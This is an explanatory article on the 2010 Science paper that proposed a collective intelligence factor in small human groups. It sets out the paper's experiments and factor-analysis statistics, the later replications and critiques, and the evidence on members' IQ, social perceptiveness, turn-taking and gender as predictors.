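# The 2010 Science paper on a collective intelligence factor in human groups

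## The question, the two experiments and the general factor they found

The collective intelligence factor, usually written c, is a statistical measure of how well a group performs across many kinds of task. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, a short report that appeared in the journal Science online on September 30, 2010 and in print a month later. The report described two experiments in which 699 people worked in 192 small groups. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. The researchers argued that a single factor explained this pattern.

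Anita Williams Woolley, the lead author, taught at Carnegie Mellon University's business school, and Christopher Chabris was a psychologist at Union College in New York. The other three worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): Thomas Malone, a professor of management; Alex Pentland, whose group at the MIT Media Lab designed the electronic badges that logged who spoke when; and Nada Hashmi, a doctoral student. The US National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and Cisco Systems were the main funders.

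Social psychologists had studied group performance for decades, but mostly one kind of task at a time. According to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a pair of meta-analyses of the research that followed the 2010 paper, the majority view until recently was that performance depends on the situation, so a team that writes good intelligence reports may be no good at drafting a strategy. The 2010 paper tested whether groups have a general level of ability that shows up in whatever they do, or whether their performance splits into several independent factors, as personality does. Malone told MIT News that the team had not known whether groups would show any general ability at all. If they did, he said, a one-hour test might predict how flexibly a top management team would respond to a wide range of problems.

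### General intelligence and factor analysis

The authors borrowed their method from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that a person who is good at one mental task is usually good at most others, even when the tasks look quite different. Scores on different tasks could instead have been unrelated, if each task drew on a separate capacity, or people strong on one task could have been weak on others, if practice at one came at the expense of the rest.

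In the lecture *Collective Intelligence as a Central Characteristic of Small Groups*, Chabris gives an example in which 111 people took seven tests of things like abstract reasoning, working memory, verbal fluency and response time. The correlation between two tests is 1 when their scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Of the 21 correlations between pairs of tests, 19 were positive. They were modest, with a high of .48 and an average of about .23.

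Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying factors that could explain why many scores correlate. It first rescales the scores so that each task has a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1, which gives five tasks a total variance of 5. It then finds the weighted combination of task scores that accounts for as much of that total as possible. This combination is the first factor, and the amount of variance it accounts for is its eigenvalue. Dividing the eigenvalue by the number of tasks gives the share of the total variance that the factor accounts for. The procedure then repeats on the remaining variance to find a second factor, and so on.

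Each task also has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variance in that task's scores that the factor accounts for, so the share is 49% for a loading of .70 and 9% for a loading of .30.

General intelligence, or g, is the first factor that emerges from scores on a varied set of mental tests. According to Woolley and colleagues, it generally accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance, and later factors account for much less. In Chabris's example it accounted for 36%. A person's g score also predicts school grades, success in many occupations and life expectancy. But g is a summary of correlations between test scores, and psychologists know little about what causes them.

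By analogy with g, the authors defined c as a group's "general ability" to carry out many different kinds of task. They measured it in the same way, but tested groups on group tasks instead of individuals on mental tests. They also meant c to be a property of the group itself and not just of the people in it. This is a much stronger claim than that some groups are better than others, because a team of three brilliant people might do well at everything simply because each of them would do so alone. To be useful as a separate idea, c has to predict performance beyond what the members' own abilities predict.

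The authors also had to avoid circularity, because a factor computed from five tasks will correlate with those tasks more or less by construction. They therefore needed a criterion task, a separate and more complex task left out of the calculation of c, to check whether groups with high c scores did better on it.

### The two experiments

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 120 participants aged 18 to 66, about half of them men. Each began by taking an IQ test made up of half the items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a visual pattern. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to 40 groups of three, and each group worked together face to face for up to five hours.

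The researchers needed varied tasks, because a battery of only logic puzzles would have shown only that some groups are good at logic puzzles. They drew on a classification by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, which sorts group tasks by the kind of coordination they require. Woolley explains its four types in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, a later chapter for the OECD. "Generate" tasks call for as wide a range of ideas as possible. "Choose" tasks require the group to converge on the best or correct answer. "Negotiate" tasks require it to settle conflicting aims, and "execute" tasks require it to coordinate physical work quickly and accurately.

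For the generating task, groups listed as many uses for a brick as they could, and the researchers scored both the number and the quality of the ideas. For the choosing task, members worked together on a set of Raven's matrices, a group version of the test each had just taken alone, and were scored on correct answers. For the negotiating task, members planned a shopping trip with one shared car. Each wanted to buy certain items at the best places, so a route that suited one member could be worse for another, and the group's score was the sum of its members' results. For the executing task, members typed a difficult text into a shared online document under time pressure. They gained credit for each word typed and lost it for errors and skipped words. These descriptions come from *Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, a set of lecture slides (Woolley, 2013).

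In the fifth task, groups reached joint judgments on moral questions. Their scores ranged from 32 to 81, on a scale that the printed paper does not explain.

Performance varied widely between groups. Brainstorming scores ranged from 9 to 55, and typing scores from 148 to 1,169.

The criterion task was checkers. At the end of the session, each group sat at a single screen, trained for five minutes, and played one match against a computer.

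Study 2 was larger, with 579 people at two sites in 152 groups of two to five. Participants took the Wonderlic Personnel Test instead of the IQ test used in Study 1, so that the results would not depend on one measure of individual ability. The researchers also collected ratings of satisfaction, motivation and group cohesion, and some groups wore Pentland's badges. The groups did the same five kinds of task as in Study 1, and a subset did five more: completing words, filling in missing letters, solving spatial problems, making estimates and reproducing a piece of art.

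For the criterion task in Study 2, groups had to design and build a house with a garage and a pool, with limited materials and under strict building codes. They had 10 minutes to plan and 20 to build. The authors modeled the task on a complex research and development problem, and cite an earlier study by Woolley, *Means vs. Ends*, in which 90 teams worked on an open-ended task. Unlike in Study 1, they also had 63 people do the design task alone, which let them see how much individual intelligence matters for the same task when no group is involved.

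### How much one factor accounted for

In Study 1 all ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, with an average of .28. The first factor accounted for a little over 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. In Study 2 they accounted for 44% and 20%. In both studies, the first factor's share was in the middle of the 30 to 50% range typical of IQ tests and more than twice the second factor's share.

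It helps to see where a figure like 43% comes from. Suppose that five tasks all correlate .28 with one another. The first eigenvalue is then

1 + (4 × .28) = 2.12,

that is, one unit for a task's correlation with itself and .28 for each of the other four. Dividing by the five available units gives 42%. The actual correlations in Study 1 were uneven, running from .12 to .50, and factor analysis gives more weight to the tasks that correlate best with the rest. This lifts the eigenvalue to about 2.16, or 43%. The percentage is therefore the average correlation of .28 in another form, and carries little extra information.

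The 43% figure is also less striking than it sounds. If the five tasks had nothing in common, each factor would have an eigenvalue of 1, and the first would still account for 20% of the variance. Sampling error raises that baseline, since some unrelated tasks will correlate by chance in any real sample. The authors allowed for this with parallel analysis, which uses simulated random data to find how large an eigenvalue chance alone tends to produce. The resulting threshold was 1.38, or 28% of the total variance, and in each study only the first factor exceeded it. So there is something in the data to explain, but it makes more sense to compare the 43% with 28% than with zero.

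The first factor's share of the variance also depends on the number of tasks. Ten tasks with the same average correlation of .28 would give a share of (1 + 9 × .28) ÷ 10, or 35%. To reach 43%, their average correlation would have to be about .37. A short battery can therefore reach the middle of the range for IQ tests with fairly modest correlations, so the match between c's percentage and g's is weaker evidence that the two factors are alike than it first appears.

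There is a stricter way to count. The 43% includes variance that is peculiar to a single task, along with plain measurement error. Principal axis extraction, a form of factor analysis that tries to count only what the tasks share, gave the first factor 31% of the variance in Study 1 and 35% in Study 2. The loadings show how unevenly that common part was spread. Rowe and colleagues list them for both studies, with all ten tasks included for Study 2:

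| Task | Loading, Study 1 | Loading, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | .73 | .61 |
| Typing | .69 | .48 |
| Shopping trip | .57 | .23 |
| Moral reasoning | .36 | .11 |
| Brainstorming | .32 | .58 |
| Word completion | – | .75 |
| Spatial problems | – | .47 |
| Missing letters | – | .47 |
| Reproducing art | – | .34 |
| Estimation | – | .32 |

Squaring the Study 1 loadings and averaging them gives the 31% again. The factor accounted for about half of the variance in matrix reasoning and typing, but only a tenth in brainstorming. In Study 2, brainstorming loaded much more strongly and the shopping trip much less, while moral reasoning had a loading of .11, which means the factor accounted for only about 1% of its variance. The squared loadings across the ten tasks averaged 22%.

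Woolley and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a model specified in advance. Their model had one factor behind all five tasks, and the observed correlations did not depart from it by more than chance would allow in either study (P = .89 in Study 1 and .32 in Study 2). Other indices of fit were good, and a further test found no significant difference in factor structure between the two studies. The researchers concluded that the results gave "strong support" for a single dominant factor. The good fit means that one factor is enough to reproduce these correlations, but it does not measure how strong the factor is, since weak correlations can fit a one-factor model perfectly well. With 40 groups, a modest departure from the model would also be hard to detect. Later researchers have disputed the single factor on several grounds.

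### Whether c predicted a separate task

The authors used the loadings from the factor analysis to give each group a score on the factor. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up by largely the same team, describes such a score as an average of the group's task scores, weighted to reflect each task's correlation with the factor. In Study 1, matrix reasoning and typing therefore counted most.

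A group's collective intelligence score, c, correlated .52 with how well the group played checkers. The members' average IQ correlated only .18 with the checkers score, and the highest member's IQ .13, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The researchers then ran a regression with both c and average IQ, to estimate how strongly each predicted the checkers score with the other held constant. The standardized coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations the predicted score changes for each standard deviation of the predictor, was .51 for c and .08 for average IQ.

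The correlation of .52 between c and checkers scores is the most impressive number in the paper. It means that c accounted for about 27% of the variance in checkers scores, which is a lot for a measure based on five miscellaneous tasks. But with 40 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly .25 to .72 by the usual formula. That overlaps the interval around the .18 for average IQ, which runs from about −.14 to .47. The prediction also didn't depend much on combining the tasks. The typing score alone correlated .44 with checkers, and the matrix, moral reasoning and shopping scores each correlated between .37 and .39. Every group also played checkers in the same session as the other tasks, so a group that was tired or getting along badly that day could have done poorly on both.

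The design task in Study 2 allows a better comparison because 63 people also did it alone. Among them, IQ predicted performance (r = .33), so the task drew on individual intelligence. When groups did it, members' average IQ correlated .18 with performance, which was not significant. In a regression with both c and average IQ, controlling for group size, the coefficient was .36 for c and .05 for average IQ. In a separate regression, the coefficient for the highest-scoring member's IQ was .12. The authors took this to mean that c measures something about a group that its members' IQ scores do not measure.

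The pattern is the same as in Study 1, though weaker. Rowe and colleagues report a simple correlation of .28 between c and the design score, or 8% of the variance, and Woolley's 2013 slides give the number of groups in this analysis as 107. With samples of this size, the difference between .33 for individuals and .18 for groups could easily arise by chance, so the study does not establish that intelligence matters less when people work together. The evidence is firmer that c predicts performance on a separate task, since it did so in both experiments, with different groups, different IQ tests and two very different criterion tasks.

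Three things besides IQ correlated significantly with a group's c score: the average social perceptiveness of its members, how equally they took turns speaking, and the proportion of women.

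## Is there one general factor, or several, or none?

The best later evidence for a single factor comes from Woolley's own team. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, about seven times as many groups as in 2010. The correlation between tasks averaged .27, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance, and a one-factor model fitted the data very well. These figures are close to the .28 and 43% from the first experiment in 2010, so that result was probably not a fluke of small samples. About half of the 22 studies were unpublished, which makes it less likely that the team pooled only its successes.

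But all 22 used the team's own battery of online tasks, developed at MIT. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, call this a major limitation, because most published studies with other batteries reached different conclusions. The pooled result is good evidence that scores on these tasks are correlated, but other tasks could still give a different answer.

### Credé and Howardson's objections

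Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for c was weak. Their main objection was that the factor accounts for very little of how groups do on many of the tasks. The correlations that Woolley and colleagues published for Study 1 illustrate this:

| Task | Correlation with c | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
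| Matrix reasoning | .86 | 74% |
| Typing | .80 | 64% |
| Shopping trip | .66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | .42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | .38 | 14% |

The five shares average 43%, the paper's headline figure, but only the shopping trip's share is close to that average. A group's c score predicts its matrix score quite well but its brainstorming score hardly at all. Even these shares overstate how much the factor explains, because each task's score is itself part of the c score. That is why the loadings from principal axis extraction are lower.

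In their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018), Woolley, Kim and Malone argue that Credé and Howardson misinterpret this evidence. Some statisticians recommend that a factor should account, on average, for at least half of the variance in its measures. In the 2021 meta-analyses by Rowe and colleagues, c accounted for an average of only 30% across 49 loadings. But when Rowe gave 85 people a short IQ test with four parts, the g factor also accounted for only 30%. Anyone who rejects c by this rule would therefore have to reject g as well, at least as that test measured it. The g factor might have accounted for more of the variance in a longer test, because this one had only four questions per part and very short tests measure imprecisely. The comparison also doesn't address the unevenness of c across tasks, and a factor that is strong in two tasks and weak in two others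 is not very general, whatever its average.

Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups had simply not tried, and that a few such groups could inflate the correlations. A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 36 of 40 groups make an effort, and that among them scores on different tasks are completely unrelated. The other four don't bother, and score two standard deviations below the rest on everything. The gap between idle and active groups adds .1 × .9 × 2² = .36 to the variance of each task, which would otherwise be 1. It adds the same amount to the covariance of each pair of tasks, a measure of how far two scores vary together. Every pair of tasks then has a correlation of

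.36 ÷ 1.36 = .26,

and the first factor accounts for about 41% of the variance in five tasks. Four idle groups could therefore produce nearly the whole of the Study 1 result.

It is unclear whether low effort in some groups produced the general factor. Woolley and colleagues reply that the data do not support this explanation, and in the 2010 study, groups' ratings of their own motivation did not predict c. The published scores weakly suggest that effort did matter. In Study 1, c ranged from 2.67 standard deviations below the mean to only 1.56 above it. Idle groups would produce that lopsided pattern, but so would a group that tried hard and did badly on every task, and some lopsidedness is common in a sample of 40.

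A more serious objection is that a group's score may largely combine its members' separate performances. In the typing task, the total is roughly the sum of what each member typed. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so a group that happens to get able members will do well on several tasks even if nobody speaks. If researchers assign people to groups at random and score each group by the average of its members' separate results, averaging shrinks the variances and covariances by the same proportion, so the correlation between two tasks is the same for groups as for individuals. If the people in Chabris's example were grouped this way and each worked in a separate room, the average correlation between the groups' scores would therefore be about .23, not far below the .28 for real groups in Study 1.

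In simulations, Credé and Howardson could eliminate most of what the tasks had in common at the group level by removing the variance that came from individual members. Positive correlations between group tasks are therefore not enough to show that c is a property of the group. Woolley and colleagues reject this explanation too, and one important finding supports them. If c were only pooled individual ability, it should rise and fall with members' average IQ, but in the 2010 study the correlation was just .15. How strongly this counts against the explanation depends on how well the studies measured IQ.

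### Evidence for several factors

In 2016 Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis, two researchers in information systems, reported that they could not find c. They had 86 groups use a text-based online tool to do three tasks: thinking of ways to attract tourists, choosing two of four college applicants, and planning a shopping trip. They write in LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another. Yet according to the table in Rowe and colleagues, the first factor accounted for 42% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. Three unrelated tasks would give 33%, and only half of the correlations in this study were positive. The percentage that made the 2010 result look impressive can therefore appear when there is little or no general factor.

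Barlow and Dennis concluded that c reflects skill at face-to-face communication and does not carry over to text. Earlier results from Woolley's team count against that explanation. Engel and colleagues found that the first factor explained 49% of the variance in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that could only type to each other. These figures are much more informative than Barlow and Dennis's because they come from eight tasks rather than three. The choice of tasks may matter more than the medium. Six of Engel's eight tasks were well-structured, meaning that they had a clear method and one correct answer, while none of Barlow and Dennis's were.

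In 2022 Valerie Graf-Drasch, Henner Gimpel, Barlow and Dennis turned this into a general proposal. They compared 21 samples and argued that groups have a single factor across well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several separate factors across tasks like brainstorming and negotiation. Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance*, reprint the comparison, with the mix of tasks in each sample and whether a factor appeared. Sorting the samples by task mix and by research team gives this picture:

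| Share of well-structured tasks | Woolley or her co-authors: samples with a factor | Other researchers: samples with a factor |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 10 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Exactly half | no samples | 2 of 4 |
| Less than half | no samples | 0 of 6 |

The rows fit the proposal perfectly, but the columns show that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of who ran the study. Woolley and her co-authors never used a battery in which less than 60% of the tasks were well structured, and other researchers only once used one in which more than half were. The four samples in the middle row, with 50 groups each, are the most informative, and they split evenly.

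The bottom row also depends on a debatable coding decision. Three of its six samples come from Bates and Gupta (2017), and the comparison lists them as showing no collective intelligence. But every correlation between their tasks was positive, and in one sample the first factor accounted for about 50% of the variance. Bates and Gupta found a factor but attributed it to members' IQ. If the question is only whether performance is positively correlated across tasks, these samples count as successes, which gives the bottom row three out of six.

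Gimpel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tasks. Some mostly require production, where members work separately and their output adds up, as in typing. Others mostly require coordination, as when a group has to agree on an estimate. As far as they know, every study that found a factor relied largely on well-structured production tasks. On such tasks, pooled ability would create a factor without any collaboration. So a factor limited to well-structured tasks could be a narrower form of c, or Credé and Howardson's objection could explain it.

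An earlier version of the analysis went further and found no general factor. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, pooled 13 studies covering 745 groups and sorted the tasks into five types. The correlations between types ran from −.17 to .17 and averaged close to zero. A one-factor model fitted poorly, and the researchers settled on three factors: generating ideas, resolving conflicts and executing tasks.

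These numbers are hard to reconcile with the raw data. Rowe and colleagues counted the correlations in 12 samples, largely from the same studies, and found that 163 out of 171 were positive. The pooled correlation between generating ideas and solving problems was −.17, whereas brainstorming and matrix reasoning correlated at .30 in Study 1. Graf and colleagues adjusted their figures for whether groups worked in person or online, and assumed that this shifted every correlation by the same amount. The adjustment probably lowered them all, so the absence of a general factor in this analysis is weak evidence against one.

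The 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues directly compared models with one factor and two. They gave 85 students, in 29 groups, two vocabulary tests and tests of matrix reasoning, brainstorming and memory for a short film. Scores on the five tests had an average correlation of .26, similar to that in the 2010 paper. A model with one factor for vocabulary and another for the other three tests fitted better than a model with a single factor. The researchers related the two factors to an old distinction between crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge) and fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems).

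Neither model fitted well. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90, the two-factor model scored .83 and the one-factor model .69. In the standard test, adding the second factor reduced the misfit statistic by 3.3, just short of the usual 3.8 cutoff for significance. A vocabulary factor was very likely to appear because two of the five tests measured vocabulary. The study gives reason not to assume one factor, but 29 groups are too few to establish two.

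Woolley's own team has moved toward a more complicated structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) went back to a dataset of the same size as the 2021 one, with 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They report that a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, explains the data better than the plausible alternatives. The model did especially well in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together.

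In a hierarchical model, the narrower factors correlate with one another, and a general factor above them accounts for those correlations. In this account, c is still the general factor. Many researchers model individual intelligence in the same way, with g above abilities such as memory and visual perception. But when there are exactly three narrower factors, the general factor has three loadings with which to reproduce three correlations, so it can normally reproduce them perfectly. A model with three correlated factors and no general factor would fit just as well. The good fit is therefore evidence that memory, attention and reasoning are separate factors, but not that there is a general factor above them. The case for c depends on how strongly the three correlate.

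### Independent replications and criterion tasks

The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues covered 19 samples, 7 of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt by Woolley's team to reproduce c succeeded, while every independent attempt partly or wholly failed. This split is a reason for caution, because researchers make many choices about tasks, scoring and analysis that can favor the result they expect.

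All correlations between tasks were positive in five of the seven independent samples (three from Bates and Gupta, one from Rowe and one from Barlow). Where Rowe and colleagues give a figure for these samples, the first factor explains between 40 and 50% of the variance, the same range as in most of the Woolley team's studies. The clearest failures are in Barlow's other two samples, which used only three tasks each. Independent researchers have therefore often reproduced the positive correlations, but they have not confirmed that a single, general property of the group explains them.

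Predicting performance on new tasks is a better test than fitting models to old ones. Rowe and colleagues combined nine results on criterion tasks from eight samples, totaling 857 groups, and found an average correlation of .26 with c (95% interval .10 to .40). That is half the correlation of .52 with checkers performance in Study 1, and it means c accounts for about 7% of the variance in performance on the criterion tasks. All but one of the samples came from Woolley and her collaborators.

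The results also varied far more than chance would explain, from −.15 to .58. The −.15 came from 248 teams that played an online video game, which is odd because Woolley's team had reported that c was linked to success in that game. If lower numbers on the game's scale meant better results, the sign should be reversed, and the simple average of the nine results would rise from .25 to .29.

The one independent result came from Rowe and colleagues' study of 29 groups, which ranked 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon and earned points for matching an expert ranking. A single c factor accounted for only 1% of the variance in the groups' scores. The sample was too small to support Rowe and colleagues' conclusion that collective intelligence is unlikely to predict performance on complex tasks. They had chosen its size to detect a correlation as large as the original .52.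 If the true value is .26, a study of 29 groups has only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

They also found that scores on the group tests correlated .47 with the grades that 30 of the students had received for group assignments at university. The students' individual IQ scores correlated with those grades nearly as strongly, at .40. The students presumably did many of those assignments with people outside their experimental group, in which case the result is better evidence about the students than about the groups in the experiment.

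A decisive replication would first need a way to select tasks that doesn't leave the choice to the researchers. *The Task Space*, a Management Science article, describes a map of 102 tasks from published experiments, rated on 24 dimensions, from which researchers can draw a deliberately varied sample. The article uses 20 of these tasks to study when groups outperform individuals. Depending on the task, groups did anywhere from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. To test c, the same groups would have to do many such tasks. Researchers could then compute c from half of the tasks and see whether it predicts performance on the other half, separately for well-structured tasks and the rest.

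The experiment would also have to separate the group's effect from its members' individual abilities. Each participant would do comparable tasks alone, and the groups would return on another day, some intact and some with their members reshuffled. If c is a property of the group, an intact group's first score should predict its second better than its members' individual scores do, and reshuffling should remove most of that advantage. If c is the members' pooled ability, individual scores should predict the reshuffled groups' scores about as well as the intact groups', and c should add little in either case. The researchers would need to decide in advance how to exclude groups that made no effort. They would also need many more groups than most earlier studies had. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .26 requires about 115 groups, and telling one factor from three probably requires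 several hundred. Ideally, Woolley's team and its critics would agree on the design and analysis before anyone collected the data.

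## Members' intelligence, social perceptiveness, turn-taking and women as predictors

Woolley and colleagues combined the groups from both experiments and looked for anything that predicted c. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not. Five other measures did:

| Measure | Correlation with c | P |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average IQ | .15 | .04 |
| Highest member's IQ | .19 | .008 |
| Members' average score on the Eyes test | .26 | .002 |
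| Turn-taking variance | −.41 | .01 |
| Proportion of women | .23 | .007 |

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, or Eyes test, measured social perceptiveness, which is skill at judging what others think or feel. Test-takers look at 36 photographs of people's eyes and pick one of four words for each person's mental state. Turn-taking variance is how unequally a group's members shared the speaking turns, so the negative correlation means that groups did worse when one or two people dominated the conversation.

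In their abstract, the authors described c as "not strongly correlated" with IQ and highlighted the other three predictors. The data are too imprecise to support that ranking. The correlation with c was .15 for average IQ and .26 for the Eyes test (about 2% and 7% of the variance), a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. Turn-taking has the largest correlation, but it comes only from the groups that wore recording badges. Judging from the P value, there were about 40 of these groups, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −.64 to −.10.

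### Whether social perceptiveness explains the result for women

The authors argued that the proportion of women in a group correlated with c largely because women score higher on social perceptiveness, which raises c. One of them said in Quartz's *The most intelligent groups aren't just a bunch of smart people* that a smart group needs social intelligence, and that it may not matter much whether men or women supply it.

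To test this, they used the Sobel test, which estimates whether the indirect path from women to perceptiveness to c differs from zero. They reported z = 1.93 and P = .03, a one-sided value that counts only results in the predicted direction. The two-sided value is .054, just above the usual .05 cutoff. In their 2014 follow-up, Engel and colleagues reported an almost identical z of 1.95, with a two-sided P of .05.

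The Sobel test also doesn't show how much of the correlation runs through social perceptiveness, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Women outscored men on the Eyes test by about a third of a standard deviation, which is equivalent to a correlation of .16 between sex and score. With random assignment, the proportion of women in a group should correlate with its average Eyes score at about .16 too. The coefficient for the Eyes score, with the proportion of women held constant, is then about .23, and the indirect path is

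.16 × .23 = .04.

This is only about a sixth of the total correlation between the proportion of women and c, which is also .23. For the indirect path to account for more than half of that correlation, the proportion of women and the Eyes score would have to correlate above .60. Measurement error in the Eyes test would make the indirect path look smaller than it is, but the test would have to be very unreliable to explain a gap this large. Social perceptiveness may explain part of the result for women, but the claim that it "largely" explains the result is hard to justify.

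The paper also reports a regression with social perceptiveness, turn-taking variance and the proportion of women as predictors. Only social perceptiveness was statistically significant (coefficient .33, P = .05), although the paper describes all three as having similar predictive power. The regression could include only groups with badge data, so it was unlikely to separate the effects of the three.

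### What random assignment shows

In ordinary workplaces, a well-run company might attract both perceptive employees and more women, while its teams do well for some other reason. Random assignment to groups removed this problem in the study. If groups with more women tended to score higher, beyond what sampling error would produce, the people in those groups must have made the difference.

It is hard to say which of the members' characteristics mattered, because the researchers assigned people to groups without varying each trait separately. The women who volunteered may have differed from the men in age, education or typing speed, and any of these could have produced the correlation between the proportion of women and collective intelligence. People who do well on the Eyes test, the measure of social perceptiveness, may also have larger vocabularies, which could explain why their groups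 did better.

Turn-taking is different because it emerged while the groups worked, rather than being assigned. Equal turns might improve performance by bringing out more of what the members know. But doing well may also relax a group, so that everyone joins in. And a group with only one capable or willing member will probably have both unequal turns and poor scores. To show that equal turn-taking improves performance, researchers would have to randomly assign some groups to a rule or tool that evens out the turns and compare their scores with those of other groups.

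### Members' intelligence

Bates and Gupta reached almost the opposite conclusion from the 2010 paper. They ran three studies with 312 people in 106 groups and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence. They found no support for the paper's claims about women and turn-taking. In a model that combined their second and third studies, IQ accounted for all of the variance in the group factor.

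Part of the gap between 2% and 80% comes from a difference in method. Bates and Gupta's model removes measurement error when estimating how IQ relates to the underlying factor, whereas the 2010 figure is a plain correlation between scores. But this difference can't explain much of the gap. Five tasks with an average correlation of .28 give a total score with a reliability of about .66, where 1 would mean no measurement error. If the IQ tests had a reliability of .80, correcting for error in both measures would raise the 2010 correlation from .15 to about .21, or 4% of the variance. Bates and Gupta's estimate of 100% also shouldn't be taken literally, since it comes from only 80 groups and is the highest value possible.

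In Study 1 of the 2010 paper, the correlation between members' average IQ and their group's score on matrix reasoning was only .19. This is puzzling because both scores came from Raven's matrices and so should be closely related. In the 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues, the equivalent correlation was .69. Both samples were small (40 and 29 groups), but a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

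The highest individual IQ in each group correlated only .33 with the group's matrix score, which counts against the possibility that a single strong member solved most of the puzzles. Some groups may instead have made little effort, as Credé and Howardson suspected. The lowest-scoring group solved only 2 puzzles, although the members of every group had averaged at least 4 when working alone. This is only a hint, because the time limits for group and individual work may have differed. If low effort distorted the group scores, it would have weakened their correlation with IQ and made c look more like a separate property of the group.

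Rowe and colleagues put more weight on the choice of tests. Many of the 2010 group tasks are unlike anything in an IQ test. In Study 1, average IQ correlated −.06 with the shopping trip score and .22 with typing. The difference in tasks helps explain why IQ predicted c weakly, but not why it predicted matrix reasoning weakly. In Rowe and colleagues' own data, IQ correlated only .24 with the total score on all the group tests. That total was a simple sum of points, and brainstorming had no maximum, so groups with many ideas could gain a lot from one task.

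In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues list the correlations between average IQ and c in five samples. The three samples from Woolley's team gave .19, .15 and −.05 (average .10), and the two independent samples gave .34 and .29 (average .32). The review has no comparable figure for Bates and Gupta, whose results would have widened the gap. Five samples are too few to show that the two sets of researchers get different results. Given the sample sizes, a gap like this would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

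Rowe and colleagues cite three earlier meta-analyses in which members' average IQ correlated .28 with group performance. The 2010 estimate was .15, with a 95% interval from .01 to .29, which just includes the older figure. Across five samples in studies of c, however, average IQ correlated only .06 with performance on the criterion tasks.

The strongest recent evidence that members' IQ predicts c comes from Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. They randomly sorted 210 Australian psychology students into 105 pairs and gave each pair three tasks with one correct answer per question. The pairs chose the DVD player that best fitted a customer's preferences, solved numerical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and did half of Raven's matrices. The researchers measured individual IQ with the other half. The members'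 average IQ correlated .65 with c.

They then ran regressions to compare the predictors. The final model also included working memory and personality, and accounted for 60% of the variance in c:

| Predictor | The 2010 predictors without IQ | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | – | .33 |
| Average confidence in own answers | – | .32 |
| Social perceptiveness | .39 | .22 |
| Inequality of turn-taking | .09 | .08 |
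| Two women (compared with two men) | −.85 | −.54 |
| One woman and one man (compared with two men) | −.15 | −.14 |

All the coefficients were significant except those for turn-taking and mixed pairs. The design favored IQ, though. One of the three group tasks was the same test that measured IQ, and on the other two, each member answered every question alone just before the pair answered it together. The pair's answers would naturally follow what its members had already worked out. The study is good evidence that IQ matters when groups do work that resembles an IQ test, but it provides little evidence about tasks like negotiation, where the 2010 correlation with IQ was close to zero.

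### Social perceptiveness and the Eyes test

Engel and colleagues found much larger correlations between the Eyes test and c than the 2010 paper did. The correlation was .53 in groups that met in person and .55 in groups that communicated only by text, whose members never saw one another's eyes. The researchers concluded that the test measures a broader ability to understand other people, which also helps in inferring unstated meaning in a chat.

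Verbal ability or general intelligence could produce the same result, since both would be as useful in a text chat as face to face. Engel and colleagues report no IQ scores, so their data can't separate these explanations. Participants also took the Eyes test after about an hour of group tasks, and anyone who had lost interest by then might have done badly on both the tasks and the test.

Blanchard and colleagues summarize several doubts about the Eyes test. It often has low internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to different items don't agree well. Many people without autism score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart. The test also mixes recognition of emotions with empathy and vocabulary. Scores near the maximum were not a problem for Engel and colleagues, whose participants averaged 24.9 out of 36 with a standard deviation of 5.2. Vocabulary is a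 more serious concern, because test-takers have to know the words for some subtle mental states. Bates and Gupta found that Eyes scores were related to IQ, and in Rowe and colleagues' 2024 study the groups' averages on the two tests correlated at .35.

Engel and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that people get similar scores when they retake it, that it distinguishes autistic people from others, and that scores change after a dose of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. These findings suggest that the test measures something real about social perception, but they don't rule out that intelligence also affects scores.

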